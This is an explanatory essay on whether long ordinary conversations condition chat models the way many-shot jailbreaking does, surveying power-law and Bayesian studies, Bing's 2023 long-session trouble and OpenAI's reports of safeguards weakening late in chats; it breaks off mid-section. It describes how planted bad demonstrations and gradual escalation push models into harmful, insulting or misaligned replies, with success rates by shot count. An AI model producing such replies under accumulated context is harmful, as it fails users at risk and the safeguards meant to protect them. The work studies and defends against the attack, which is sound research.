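# Ordinary conversations as unintended many-shot conditioning of chat models

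## Long chats, in-context learning and the question at issue

A chat model is a large language model (a program that continues text) that a developer has trained further to answer messages as an assistant. ChatGPT and Claude are two widely used examples. Some people talk to them for hours at a time, and developers have found that a model can behave worse late in a long conversation than at the start.

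Research on many-shot jailbreaking suggests one possible explanation. In this attack, someone fills the model's input with dozens to hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant does something forbidden, then adds a forbidden request. The more dialogues the attacker supplies, the more likely the model is to continue the pattern. A long ordinary chat also fills the input with dialogue, and the question is whether that dialogue conditions the model in the same way, even though nobody wrote it for that purpose.

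### From one turn to the next

A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. The model retains nothing between turns, so by default the application sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement. At the fortieth turn, the model receives one long document with thirty-nine exchanges and a new message at the end, and it produces the next reply from the whole document. Both companies also offer to keep the history on their own servers, so that the application sends only what is new. The earlier text still goes into the model, and OpenAI still bills for it as input.

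The model writes its reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software randomly draws one using those probabilities and adds it to the text, repeating until the reply ends. Because the draw is random, the same conversation can get a good reply on one attempt and a bad one on the next, so a claim that long chats go wrong is about how often this happens.

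A model's context window is all the text it can use for a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as opposed to the much larger body of text used in training. If a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a recipe an hour later, the model can take the allergy into account only if that message, or some note of it, is still in the window. The edition of Anthropic's page that covers Claude 4.6 gives a standard window size of 200,000 tokens, enough for 400 exchanges at an assumed 500 tokens each. But the window does not always hold the whole conversation. A chat application may drop the oldest turns first, and some services use compaction, which replaces early turns with a summary. A summary describes the old replies without reproducing them, so whatever effect they had as examples may be lost.

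With memory features on, a new chat may not be a fresh start. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through past chats and supplies what it gathers as context for new ones. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics during a chat and carries them into later conversations. These features add to the text the model works from without changing the model itself. Anyone comparing a long chat with a truly new one has to switch them off. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a temporary chat with an "Unpersonalized" setting, but even there the company may use limited safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations, where a clean comparison would be most useful.

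### Examples in the context, and the training they compete with

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and the weights stay fixed while people chat with it. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour that comes from what is in its context instead. For example, if the assistant has answered three questions about capital cities in rhyme earlier in a conversation, it will probably rhyme its answer to a fourth, even if nobody told it to rhyme.

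Each of those question-and-answer pairs is a shot, or demonstration, meaning a pair in the context where the assistant shows the behaviour a researcher wants to study. Whether a pair counts as a shot depends on that behaviour. The three pairs are shots of both rhyming and getting capitals right.

The chat format doesn't require the model to have written the assistant's turns. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude and can be synthetic. A shot is a planted demonstration if the model under test did not write its reply, and many-shot jailbreaking consists of planted demonstrations. In an ordinary chat, the model wrote all of the assistant's replies itself, and it is an open question how much difference that makes.

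Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests and to respond with care to people at risk. It changes the model's weights, so it is in place before the first message arrives. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions and to answer with supportive language, and ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line. Separate programs called classifiers check the output and block some of the harmful responses that the training fails to prevent.

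A late-session failure is misbehaviour that appears deep in a long conversation and would not appear if the same request opened a new one. For example, a model might refuse to write a fake doctor's note when asked in the first message, but write it when a user asks in the same words after three hours of friendly talk. To test whether the earlier conversation mattered, one could paste the request into several new chats and count the refusals. This test is hard to apply to requests that make no sense without the earlier messages, such as "now do the same for my brother".

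### What Microsoft and OpenAI reported

Microsoft gave an early public account of such failures after opening a chat feature in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users in February 2023. It published its first findings after about a week, on 15 February according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of fifteen or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be "prompted/provoked" into replies that were unhelpful or out of keeping with the intended tone. TechRadar covered the findings under the headline *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.

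Microsoft suggested two possible causes but had not demonstrated either. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, which could produce a style Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting and that most users would not encounter it. Shortly afterwards, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a limit of five turns per session and fifty per day, with the context cleared at the end of each session.

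Reflecting the user's tone is close to in-context learning, since the style of the context shapes the style of the reply, but it isn't quite many-shot conditioning, where the pattern lies in the assistant's own earlier answers. Confusion over which question is current sounds more like a length effect, a change in behaviour caused by the amount of context regardless of its content. A cap on chat length would have helped under any of these explanations, because clearing the context removes the user's tone, the assistant's old replies and the length all at once. Its success therefore can't show which explanation is right. It is also unclear how much of the trouble was organic drift, meaning change that nobody designed a conversation to produce, because the word "provoked" suggests that some users were trying to cause it.

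OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can be less reliable in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". In its example, a user who first mentions suicidal intent gets a hotline number, but many messages later might get an answer that goes against the safeguards. The training is stored in weights that do not change during a chat, so only its effect on the replies can weaken. OpenAI did not say what causes this, although the same post did give a cause for another fault, in which content that should have been blocked was not. Classifiers usually underestimated how severe that content was.

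Two later OpenAI posts report progress but do not establish the mechanism. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described a new test set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios the company chose because they were likely to go wrong. It estimated that OpenAI's latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company gave no starting rates for the improvements.

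The 2026 post explains that a request can look harmless alone but mean something else after earlier signs of distress, and OpenAI trained the model to make that connection. When a model misses it, the earlier conversation has too little influence on the reply, whereas in many-shot conditioning it would have too much. Either problem could cause a bad answer at turn 200, and the transcript alone may not show which one did.

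### The hypothesis in four premises

Since the weights stay fixed, a lasting difference between the first turn and the two-hundredth has to come from the input, if one leaves aside the filters that a company runs around the model and any switch to another model midway. In-context learning in the broad sense covers much of that difference almost by definition. It includes, for instance, a model that follows an instruction the user gave an hour ago. The hypothesis at issue is narrower. It holds that accumulated exchanges work as demonstrations, the way invented dialogues do in the attack, and that this is what produces late-session failures. For that to be right, four things have to be true:

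1. Planted demonstrations change a model's behaviour in a predictable way as their number grows.
2. The turns of an ordinary chat act on the model as demonstrations.
3. In the sessions that fail, those turns point towards the failure.
4. There are enough of them to outweigh the model's default behaviour.

Experiments on many-shot jailbreaking directly test the claim about planted demonstrations, because the researcher chooses the number of shots and can measure how probable the bad reply becomes. The claim gains support if the same form of curve fits different models and behaviours, and if a curve fitted to a few shots predicts the effect of many. But even a very good fit would not show that ordinary conversations have the same effect, because planted shots typically repeat one kind of behaviour without interruption, while a real conversation may switch back and forth between topics such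 as a divorce and a recipe.

It is harder to test whether ordinary turns act as demonstrations, because in a real chat the length, the user's mood and the number of earlier replies all change together. An experimenter can separate them by taking a finished conversation and rewriting the assistant's replies while keeping the user's messages and the overall length the same. The earlier replies were acting as demonstrations if the next reply follows the rewritten ones, but something else was responsible if it does not change.

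Studies of persona drift, the gradual movement of a model away from its assigned character, give less direct evidence. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had one model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several subject areas, and tracked the internal activity of the model that answered. That activity stayed within the range typical of an assistant in conversations about coding and writing. It moved furthest away in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, although the simulated user attempted no jailbreak. The content of the conversations seems to matter, since the number of turns alone does not easily explain the difference. But that content includes the user's messages as well as the model's replies, and a shift in internal activity is not itself misbehaviour.

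There are also rival explanations for drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they suspected attention decay, in which the opening instructions carry less and less weight as the conversation grows. That would weaken a model's assigned character even if none of the intervening turns gave it a bad example to copy.

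The hypothesis assumes that the earlier replies in a chat demonstrate bad behaviour, which is easy to overlook. Most replies in most chats are acceptable, so if in-context learning were the only influence, a long, uneventful chat should make a model steadier. OpenAI's own example raises this problem, since the early reply with the hotline number demonstrates the right response. For the hypothesis to explain such a case, the replies in between must have gradually worsened, perhaps through small concessions that each looked harmless, until they outweighed the good ones. Transcripts of failed sessions, scored reply by reply, could show whether this decline came before the failure. Even then, the evidence would not be conclusive, because sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with and flatter users, could have affected both the early replies and the late one.

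The remaining question is whether ordinary chats have enough turns. Answering it requires measuring the crossover point, the number of shots at which another character becomes more probable than the default one, for the same model and behaviour as the failures being explained, and comparing it with the length of the sessions in which they occur. There are few public figures on session length. Microsoft reported in 2023 that only about 1% of Bing chats had 50 or more messages, or some 25 turns if it counted both sides, but those users were early testers of a search engine, and their chats are weak evidence of how long someone talks to a chatbot they confide in every night. Bing's trouble began at around fifteen questions, fewer than the dozens to hundreds of dialogues that the attack uses. Perhaps a lapse in tone takes fewer examples to produce than a forbidden answer does, or each turn of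 a heated conversation has more effect than a planted one. Demonstrations may also have had little to do with it.

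## What the power law for planted demonstrations says

Good evidence supports the first of the four premises, that planted demonstrations change a model's behaviour predictably as their number grows. Most of it goes back to *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., NeurIPS 2024). The models in that paper are now old, but later studies have applied its method to other models.

### How the experiments worked

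The researchers had a model write hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly. They used a "helpful-only" model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They shuffled its question-and-answer pairs, laid them out as a conversation between a user and the target model, and added a new question at the end. The target model received the whole conversation as a single input. The basic attack required access through an API, the interface developers use, because apps such as ChatGPT did not let a user insert a false history.

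Some of the questions were forbidden requests, in four categories that included deception and discrimination. Others were yes-or-no questions about personality, where the bad behaviour was to answer as a psychopath or a narcissist would. The rest were harmless questions, such as whether the model knew anything about Cantonese opera, and the bad behaviour was to insult the user.

Anil and colleagues report that the attack on Claude 2.0 did not work at all with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. This fairly describes the results for deceptive, violent and hateful requests. For requests about deception, the share of harmful replies was 0.4% at 4 shots, 6% at 16, 37% at 64 and 73% at 205. For violent and hateful requests, it was zero at 16 shots and 39% at 205. Insults took far fewer shots. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8, so the attack probably had some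 effect at 5.

The researchers also put the personality questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. All five models adopted the bad behaviour after around 128 shots, and with more shots nearly all of their answers were harmful.

The number of shots needed to change a model therefore depends on the behaviour. In the Bing case, Microsoft saw trouble at around fifteen questions. Fifteen exchanges would be too few to get Claude 2.0 to answer a violent request but more than enough to make it rude, and much of Bing's trouble was with tone. However, every earlier reply in the experiment was an insult. Bing's earlier replies presumably weren't, since people would otherwise have complained well before the fifteenth question.

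### The formula

Counting harmful replies reveals little when they are very rare. A model might give a harmful reply once in a million attempts with one shot and once in a thousand with ten, but a test of a hundred attempts would probably find none in either case. The researchers therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Lower values mean the reply is more likely: a certain reply has a value of 0, a probability of 50% gives about 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6.

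For all the kinds of bad behaviour they tested, the average value followed this formula:

expected negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. "Expected" means that the value is an average over many final questions and many selections of demonstrations. The other symbols are numbers that the researchers fit to the data:

- C is the intercept, which sets how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start. With one shot, the value is C + K.
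- α (alpha) is the exponent, which sets how fast added shots make the reply likelier. If α is 0.5, it takes four times as many shots to halve the first term. If α is 1, it takes only twice as many.
- K is a floor, which the value approaches as the number of shots grows. If K is 0, enough shots make the harmful reply almost certain. If K is 3, its probability levels off at about 5%.

This relation is a power law because it depends on n raised to a fixed power. When K is 0, it appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The steepness of the line is α, so researchers also call the exponent the slope. Someone who has measured the effect of a few dozen shots can use the formula to estimate the effect of a few hundred.

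The formula has no value at zero shots, because it would divide by zero. This is a problem for ordinary chats, which start with no bad examples. Anil and colleagues also tried a variant that stays finite at zero, and it fit the results of a psychopathy test well even at small numbers of shots. They note that it may fit well only because it has an extra parameter.

### From likelihood to failure rate

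The rate at which a model fails follows a different curve from the power law. Suppose, using numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple, that C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is 0, and that only one harmful reply is possible.

| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

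Each row has four times as many shots as the one above it and half the negative log-likelihood. But the probability rises about 150-fold between the first row and the second, and less than twofold between the last two. Someone who tried the model a few times at each length would see no failures at 1 or 4 shots, an occasional failure at 16, and frequent failures at 64. The model's behavior would appear to change suddenly between 4 and 64 shots, even though the underlying curve is smooth.

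If ordinary conversations followed a curve like this, a chat could move a long way towards failure before anyone saw a bad reply. Good replies in the first ten turns would be weak evidence that the fortieth would also be good, and a sudden failure would not show that the last message caused it.

Real measurements do not convert this neatly, for two reasons. The first is that the formula describes an average negative log-likelihood over prompts, and converting that average to a probability makes the model look safer than it is when the prompts differ a lot. Suppose the harmful reply has a probability of 90% after one prompt and 0.1% after another. The model will fail on about 45% of attempts, but the average negative log-likelihood is about 3.5, which converts to a probability of only 3%.

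The other reason is that the measured probability is for one exact reply. Anil and colleagues calculated the value for a reply by adding up the values for all its tokens, so long replies tend to have high totals. On the insult questions the total was on the order of 100, which corresponds to a probability with more than forty zeros after the decimal point. Yet Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time, because there are many ways to insult someone and the calculation covers only one of them. The conversion works best for the yes-or-no personality questions, where the whole reply is one word. For longer replies, researchers can use the power law to estimate how the likelihood changes as shots accumulate, but they have to sample replies to find out how often the model misbehaves.

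### Ordinary tasks and unusual formats

The same kind of curve appears without an attack. Anil and colleagues gave examples from six sets of harmless questions, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense reasoning, to the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. The correct answers became more likely as the number of examples grew, following a power law.

This gives some support to the idea that ordinary chats condition a model, since it suggests that the attack relies on a general ability to learn from context. If so, there is no reason why only invented dialogues should have an effect. But different processes can produce curves of the same shape, and the researchers claim only "some evidence" of a shared mechanism. They showed that even a very simplified model of how a network combines information from its examples leads to a power law. Others derive the learning curve from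 Bayesian updating, or treat the examples as a temporary form of training. The harmless tasks also used exam-like examples with a right answer, unlike a conversation about someone's divorce.

In the insult experiment, the researchers changed the labels that mark who is speaking, for instance by translating them into another language. This moved the intercept substantially but barely changed the slope. A model can therefore pick up a pattern from text that does not look exactly like its own earlier turns. In an ordinary chat, such text might include a story with a cruel narrator or a long exchange that the user has pasted in. The experiment did not test such material, but if it does act as demonstrations, counting only the assistant's own replies would underestimate the number of demonstrations in the context.

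In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer shots because they learned faster from the context. This is a reason not to assume that the problem disappears as models improve, but we can't use it to predict how a current model will behave, because developers have changed the safety training as well as the size.

### Narrow examples

In the main experiments, the final question was of the same kind as the demonstrations. Conversations change topic, so it matters whether bad examples of one kind lead to bad behaviour of another. Anil and colleagues tested this with final requests about deception. Demonstrations from the discrimination category alone failed to get harmful replies, but demonstrations drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. For most other target categories, leaving out demonstrations of the target category weakened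 the attack, but the effect still grew with the number of shots.

This evidence suggests that overpraising a user's poems all evening would not make a model willing to help with fraud. A chat in which the model had given in to the user on many different things would be more worrying.

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, seem to have found the opposite. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow bad examples. Betley et al. (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, had reported it in models trained further on a narrow dataset. Afonin and colleagues tested whether examples in the context could cause it without any training, using models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families. With 16 narrow examples, between 1% and 24% of replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject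 of the examples. Some misaligned replies appeared with as few as 2 examples. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent misaligned replies.

The two results are compatible because the experiments ended with different kinds of question. Anil and colleagues ended with a forbidden request, so the demonstrations had to overcome the model's training to refuse. Afonin and colleagues ended with a benign question that the model was going to answer anyway, so the examples only had to change the character of the answer. A narrow set of examples may be enough to do that some of the time and still be too weak to overcome a refusal. The two groups also tested different models, and we can learn little about those models from the published rates alone.

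The insult results fit this explanation. Those questions were also harmless, and a handful of examples again had a large effect. In both cases the bad behaviour lay in how the model answered an acceptable question. Most messages in an ordinary chat are acceptable questions, so these experiments resemble it more closely than the ones with forbidden requests do. An ordinary chat can also contain as many examples as these experiments used. The effect was far from uniform, though. Even in the worst combination of model and subject, about three quarters of the replies were fine after 16 examples of bad behaviour.

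The apparent purpose of the examples also seems to matter. Afonin and colleagues found that telling a model to put safety first reduced the misalignment. They explain the effect as a conflict between a model's safety goals and its tendency to follow the context. In the earlier training experiments, Betley et al. found that the misalignment did not appear when the dataset included a harmless reason for the bad examples, such as a lesson on security. If the same is true within a conversation, a villain's lines in a novel should affect the model less than the same lines with no explanation. The training result alone doesn't establish this, but it would be simple to test.

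### What safety training changes

Developers want safety training to stop a model from learning bad behaviour from its context. Anil and colleagues tracked the power law while they trained models with the two standard methods, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries out replies and receives scores. Both methods raised the intercept, so harmful replies started out less likely, but neither reduced the exponent, so each added shot still made them more likely.

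In the table's invented example, where C is 10 and α is 0.5, the harmful reply becomes more likely than not at about 210 shots. If training doubles C, that point moves to about 830 shots, and if training halves α, it moves to about 43,000. A context window of 200,000 tokens holds only about 400 exchanges, so even doubling C would put the halfway point out of reach in this example. That may be good enough for a product with a fixed window, but not if the window grows or something else in the context lowers C again.

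The researchers then trained models against the attack itself, using good replies to attacks of up to 10 shots. They tested the supervised version on attacks of up to 30 shots. The intercept rose again, and the exponent stayed roughly the same.

In the same experiment, after enough supervised training, examples of good behaviour in the context stopped making good behaviour more likely, apparently because the model had already learned it. Examples of bad behaviour still made bad behaviour more likely. If chat models are generally like this, a hundred good replies do little to make a model more reliable, while bad replies still make further bad ones more likely. This weakens the argument that a long, uneventful chat should improve reliability. The experiment does not show what effect a few bad replies have among many good ones, because each context contained examples of only one kind.

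Some tests of defences did mix good examples with bad. Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals in front of an attack with 205 shots, and the share of harmful replies fell only from 61% to 54%. The refusals were outnumbered about ten to one, and they also came first, furthest from the final request. A written warning before and after the attack brought the share down to 2%. The number of demonstrations therefore isn't all that matters, since a short instruction can outweigh a couple of hundred of them.

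*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at position by adding a single refusal to an attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta whose weights are public. On one set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the refusal, 58% with it at the beginning, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the very end, after the final request. The last result is hard to interpret, because another question and a refusal then separate the request from the model's reply, and the model may simply fail to return to the request. But the difference between the beginning and the middle suggests that a recent good reply has more effect than an old one. The power law includes the total number of shots but not their order, which could matter a great deal in an ordinary chat, where a refusal at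 turn 5 may be followed by sixty turns of something else.

### The replication on Llama 3.1 8B

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) repeated the basic experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same power-law relation. It used three sets of harmful questions and the insult questions from the original study, and two other models judged whether each reply was appropriate.

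Insults again took the fewest demonstrations. With none, about 2% of the replies to the insult questions were inappropriate. With 4 the share was 42%, and with 48 it was 96 or 97%, depending on the judge. On the three sets of harmful questions, 4 demonstrations had little effect. The longest attacks (48 demonstrations for two sets and 28 for the third) produced inappropriate replies between 21% and 46% of the time. Panickssery had also worked on the original study, so this is not a fully independent check. But it used a different company's model, which makes it less likely that the early effect on tone was specific to Claude 2.0.

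They then trained the model on about 4,000 examples, which included both normal conversations and attacks that ended in a good reply. After this, at most 4% of replies to the longest attacks were inappropriate. The training also flattened the slope substantially and, on some question sets, removed the downward trend. This contradicts the earlier finding that training moves only the intercept.

Ackerman and Panickssery think the difference comes from their training data. Half of their attack examples used the model's real speaker labels and half used imitations, and they report that without the imitations the improvement did not extend beyond the training set. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in other ways. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and they worked within a window of 8,192 tokens, so they could not check whether the slope stayed flat over hundreds of shots. On one set of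 harmful questions the slope still pointed downwards after training, and they estimated that jailbreaks would begin to appear at around 256 shots. Training seems able to change the exponent in at least one small model over a few dozen shots, but it is not yet known whether it can do so in a large model over a long context.

The model kept its general ability to learn from context after the training. It performed as well as before on a task it could solve only by working out a rule from examples. This matters because a model that ignored its context would be useless in conversation, and Anil and colleagues had worried that protecting against bad examples without losing the benefit of good ones might be difficult.

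The study also included a comparison that later work on the attack often lacks. The researchers gave both versions of the model long histories in which the assistant had done nothing wrong, such as a series of harmless exchanges or of harmful requests it had refused. Neither version produced a truly inappropriate reply, so in this model a long history did not cause bad behaviour without bad examples. But the histories were limited to a window of 8,192 tokens, which holds only about sixteen exchanges of 500 tokens each. One set came from real people's conversations with chatbots, but the researchers used these as examples of benign exchanges, so it remains unclear what happens when a user pushes back or grows upset.

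### Newer models

Some newer models resist planted demonstrations better than Claude 2.0 did. Chen and colleagues tested several without any added defence. At 256 shots, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, and both rates had risen with the number of shots. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were at around 10% in a test that used fewer shots. The attack succeeded more often on the small models. The rate on Qwen2.5 7B rose from 22% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256, while the rate on Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots.

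The shot counts for the small models are uncertain, because the paper also reports 63.5% and 39.5% as results at 32 shots. A power law in the likelihood has no peak, so if the peak for Llama is real, either the failure rate had stopped following the power law or something else, such as confusion over a very long prompt, was making harmful answers less likely.

The method of judging could also have inflated the rates. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that this judge does not distinguish a harmful answer to the request from harmful text copied from the demonstrations. The paper was mainly concerned with models that might echo the prompt because researchers had removed some of their weights, so the problem may be smaller in intact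 models. Using a different harmfulness score, it still found that the intact models it tested became more harmful as the number of shots rose from 0 to 256.

Chen and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and 2025, and a rate of 10% for one of them is a poor guide to the rate for a model released since. The upward trend is probably more durable, because it has appeared in models from several companies with different safety training.

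A model that resists planted demonstrations may still be vulnerable in a long conversation. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that gradually escalates a conversation towards something harmful. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 46% of requests in one benchmark and every request in another, while planted demonstrations succeeded on about 10% in each. The gradual attack is more like an ordinary chat because it develops over several turns, but someone is still steering it towards a harmful reply.

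## How much evidence one turn carries

In the experiments behind the power law, every earlier reply was bad. An ordinary chat might contain a few bad replies, more good ones, and many irrelevant ones. Estimating the effect of this mixture requires a theory of how much a single turn contributes. One approach treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence.

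### Odds between two characters

A language model learns from text by all sorts of people, so it can continue a conversation in the voice of a polite assistant or a contemptuous one. On the Bayesian account, the text so far is evidence about which character is speaking, and the next reply depends on its balance. The simplest version has only two characters, the default assistant and one alternative. Suppose the alternative is a rude assistant, with odds of 1 to 1,000 in its favour when the chat begins.

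Each turn multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the rude character would produce that turn divided by the probability that the default character would. Suppose the assistant answers a sincere question with a sarcastic remark that the rude character would make 20% of the time and the default character 5% of the time. The ratio is 4, so the odds rise to 4 to 1,000. Five such remarks multiply the odds by 1,024 and make them about even. With a ratio of only 1.1, reaching even odds would take 73 remarks.

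A polite reply has a ratio below 1 and moves the odds back towards the default. Many replies have a ratio close to 1 because both characters would say the same thing, such as naming Paris as the capital of France. A long chat can therefore contain very little evidence either way. The ratio also depends on which alternative is compared with the default. Lavish praise for a mediocre poem is good evidence that the character is a flatterer but almost no evidence that it is a fraudster.

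The natural logarithm of the odds is easier to work with than the odds themselves, because multiplication becomes addition. Log odds of 0 mean the two characters are equally likely, and negative values mean the default is more likely. Odds of 1 to 1,000 correspond to log odds of −6.9, and multiplying the odds by a ratio of 4 adds 1.4. The evidence per turn is the amount one turn adds to or subtracts from the log odds.

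### A formula for many shots

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the case where every demonstration favours the alternative character. They start by counting the answers that conflict with each character, which after N demonstrations is N for the default and zero for the alternative. If every conflict counted equally, the log odds of the alternative would rise linearly with N.

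Real models seem to learn more slowly than that, so the researchers borrow the shape of the power law and assume that later examples add less. The nth example contributes A × n^(−α), where A is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions from the first example to the Nth gives approximately A/(1−α) × N^(1−α). If γ (gamma) stands for A/(1−α), and b for the log odds before any demonstrations, the result is:

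log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

The full version has another term for steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity. That term is zero in an ordinary chat. (An earlier equation in the paper has the opposite signs. The form here follows the final model, in which higher log odds favour the alternative.)

The crossover point, N*, is the number of shots at which the log odds reach 0. At that point γ × N^(1−α) equals −b, so:

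N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

For example, if b is −8, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the alternative starts at odds of about 1 to 3,000, and the evidence grows with the square root of the number of shots. The crossover comes at 8 squared, or 64 shots.

| Shots | Log odds | Probability of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 16 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 36 | −2 | 12% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 2 | 88% |
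| 144 | 4 | 98% |

The log odds rise by 2 from each row to the next, but the probability rises by 0.2 percentage points at the start, 38 points just before the crossover, and 10 points at the end. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). It cannot go below 0 or above 1, so it changes slowly near both limits even when evidence accumulates steadily. Each shot also adds less to the log odds than the one before, from 1 for the first shot to about 0.06 for the 64th.

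### How well the formula fits

The researchers tested the formula mainly with yes-or-no personality questions like those Anil and colleagues had used. They chose five personas, including a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The in-character answer was yes for half of the questions and no for the other half, so a model could not succeed just by repeating one word.

They placed 0 to 128 shots before the final question, averaged the results over 100 random selections, and repeated this at many steering strengths. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They fit the formula separately for each model and persona.

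The formula's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities on data left out of the fitting at 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the crossover points, the correlations were 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula fit the much larger Llama 3.1 70B equally well, but that model took on the personas after only a few examples.

The high correlation is impressive, but it does not show that someone could measure the first ten turns and predict the hundredth, which matters most for long chats. The researchers left out some strengths of steering, not some numbers of shots, so they fitted the formula to data from the whole range of 0 to 128 shots. Correlation is also a lenient measure here, since many S-shaped curves with roughly the right midpoint would do well. Because the researchers fitted averages, the formula may be much worse at predicting any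 single conversation.

Steering towards a persona moved the whole curve to the left, so the model needed fewer shots, and steering away from it moved the curve to the right. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in b, the starting log odds. If an instruction or a dark topic in an ordinary chat also raises b, the same turns would have more effect after it than before. They didn't test this, but it would explain how two chats of equal length could turn out very differently.

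### Applying it to ordinary turns

Ordinary turns differ from planted ones in strength and direction. The following numbers, invented to illustrate how much this could matter, use α = 0.5 and γ = 1 for a turn as informative as a planted shot.

| Starting log odds | Turns | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | All at full strength, all towards the alternative | 64 |
| −8 | All a tenth as informative | 6,400 |
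| −8 | Full strength, 55% towards the alternative and 45% towards the default | 6,400 |
| −4 | All at full strength, all towards the alternative | 16 |

If each turn is a tenth as informative, γ falls to 0.1, and the crossover is 80 squared instead of 8 squared. The mixed conversation has the same crossover because the formula depends on the difference between the two counts of conflicts. With 55% of turns on one side and 45% on the other, that difference is a tenth of the total. With an even split, the model would never reach the crossover, however long the chat.

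At 500 tokens per exchange, 6,400 exchanges would take 3.2 million tokens, sixteen times a window of 200,000. On these assumptions, a model with a strong default character is safe from the gradual accumulation of weak or mixed evidence. A model with a weaker default is much less safe. Halving the starting log odds from −8 to −4 cuts the crossover from 64 exchanges to 16. Because these numbers are invented, their closeness to the fifteen questions after which Microsoft saw trouble with Bing is not evidence for the formula. The formula does allow an early change when the starting odds are favourable and the turns nearly all point the same way.

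The figure of 6,400 turns for the mixed chat depends heavily on an assumption that the experiment did not test. The formula gives each turn less weight the more turns came before it, whichever side those turns supported. But perhaps turns on opposite sides cancel out first, and the reduction depends only on the surplus. The mixed chat would then need a surplus of 64 turns towards the alternative, which takes 640 turns instead of 6,400. That is still a very long chat, but some context windows could hold it. All the demonstrations in the experiment supported the same side, so its data cannot show which version is right.

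The crossover is also a high bar for failure, because the alternative has a 50% probability at that point. A company with millions of users would care about a failure rate of 1%. In the first row of the table, the probability reaches 1% after about 12 shots. With turns a tenth as informative, it takes about 1,160 shots. The ratio between ordinary and planted turns is just as large at 1%, but both figures are less than a fifth of the corresponding crossover.

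### Does evidence fade as it accumulates?

The Bayesian formula is partly based on the power law but does not reproduce it. In the example with a crossover at 64, the negative log-likelihood of an in-character reply falls by 14% between 1 and 4 shots and by 83% between 16 and 64. Under a power law with no floor, it would fall by the same percentage each time the number of shots quadrupled. The two formulas can't both be exactly right, but noisy measurements over a limited range may not show which is better.

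Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared several such formulas. Their own is closer to textbook Bayesian inference. It gives each possible task or character a starting probability and assumes that every example is equally informative, so the log odds change linearly with the number of examples. An added efficiency coefficient sets how much a model learns from each example.

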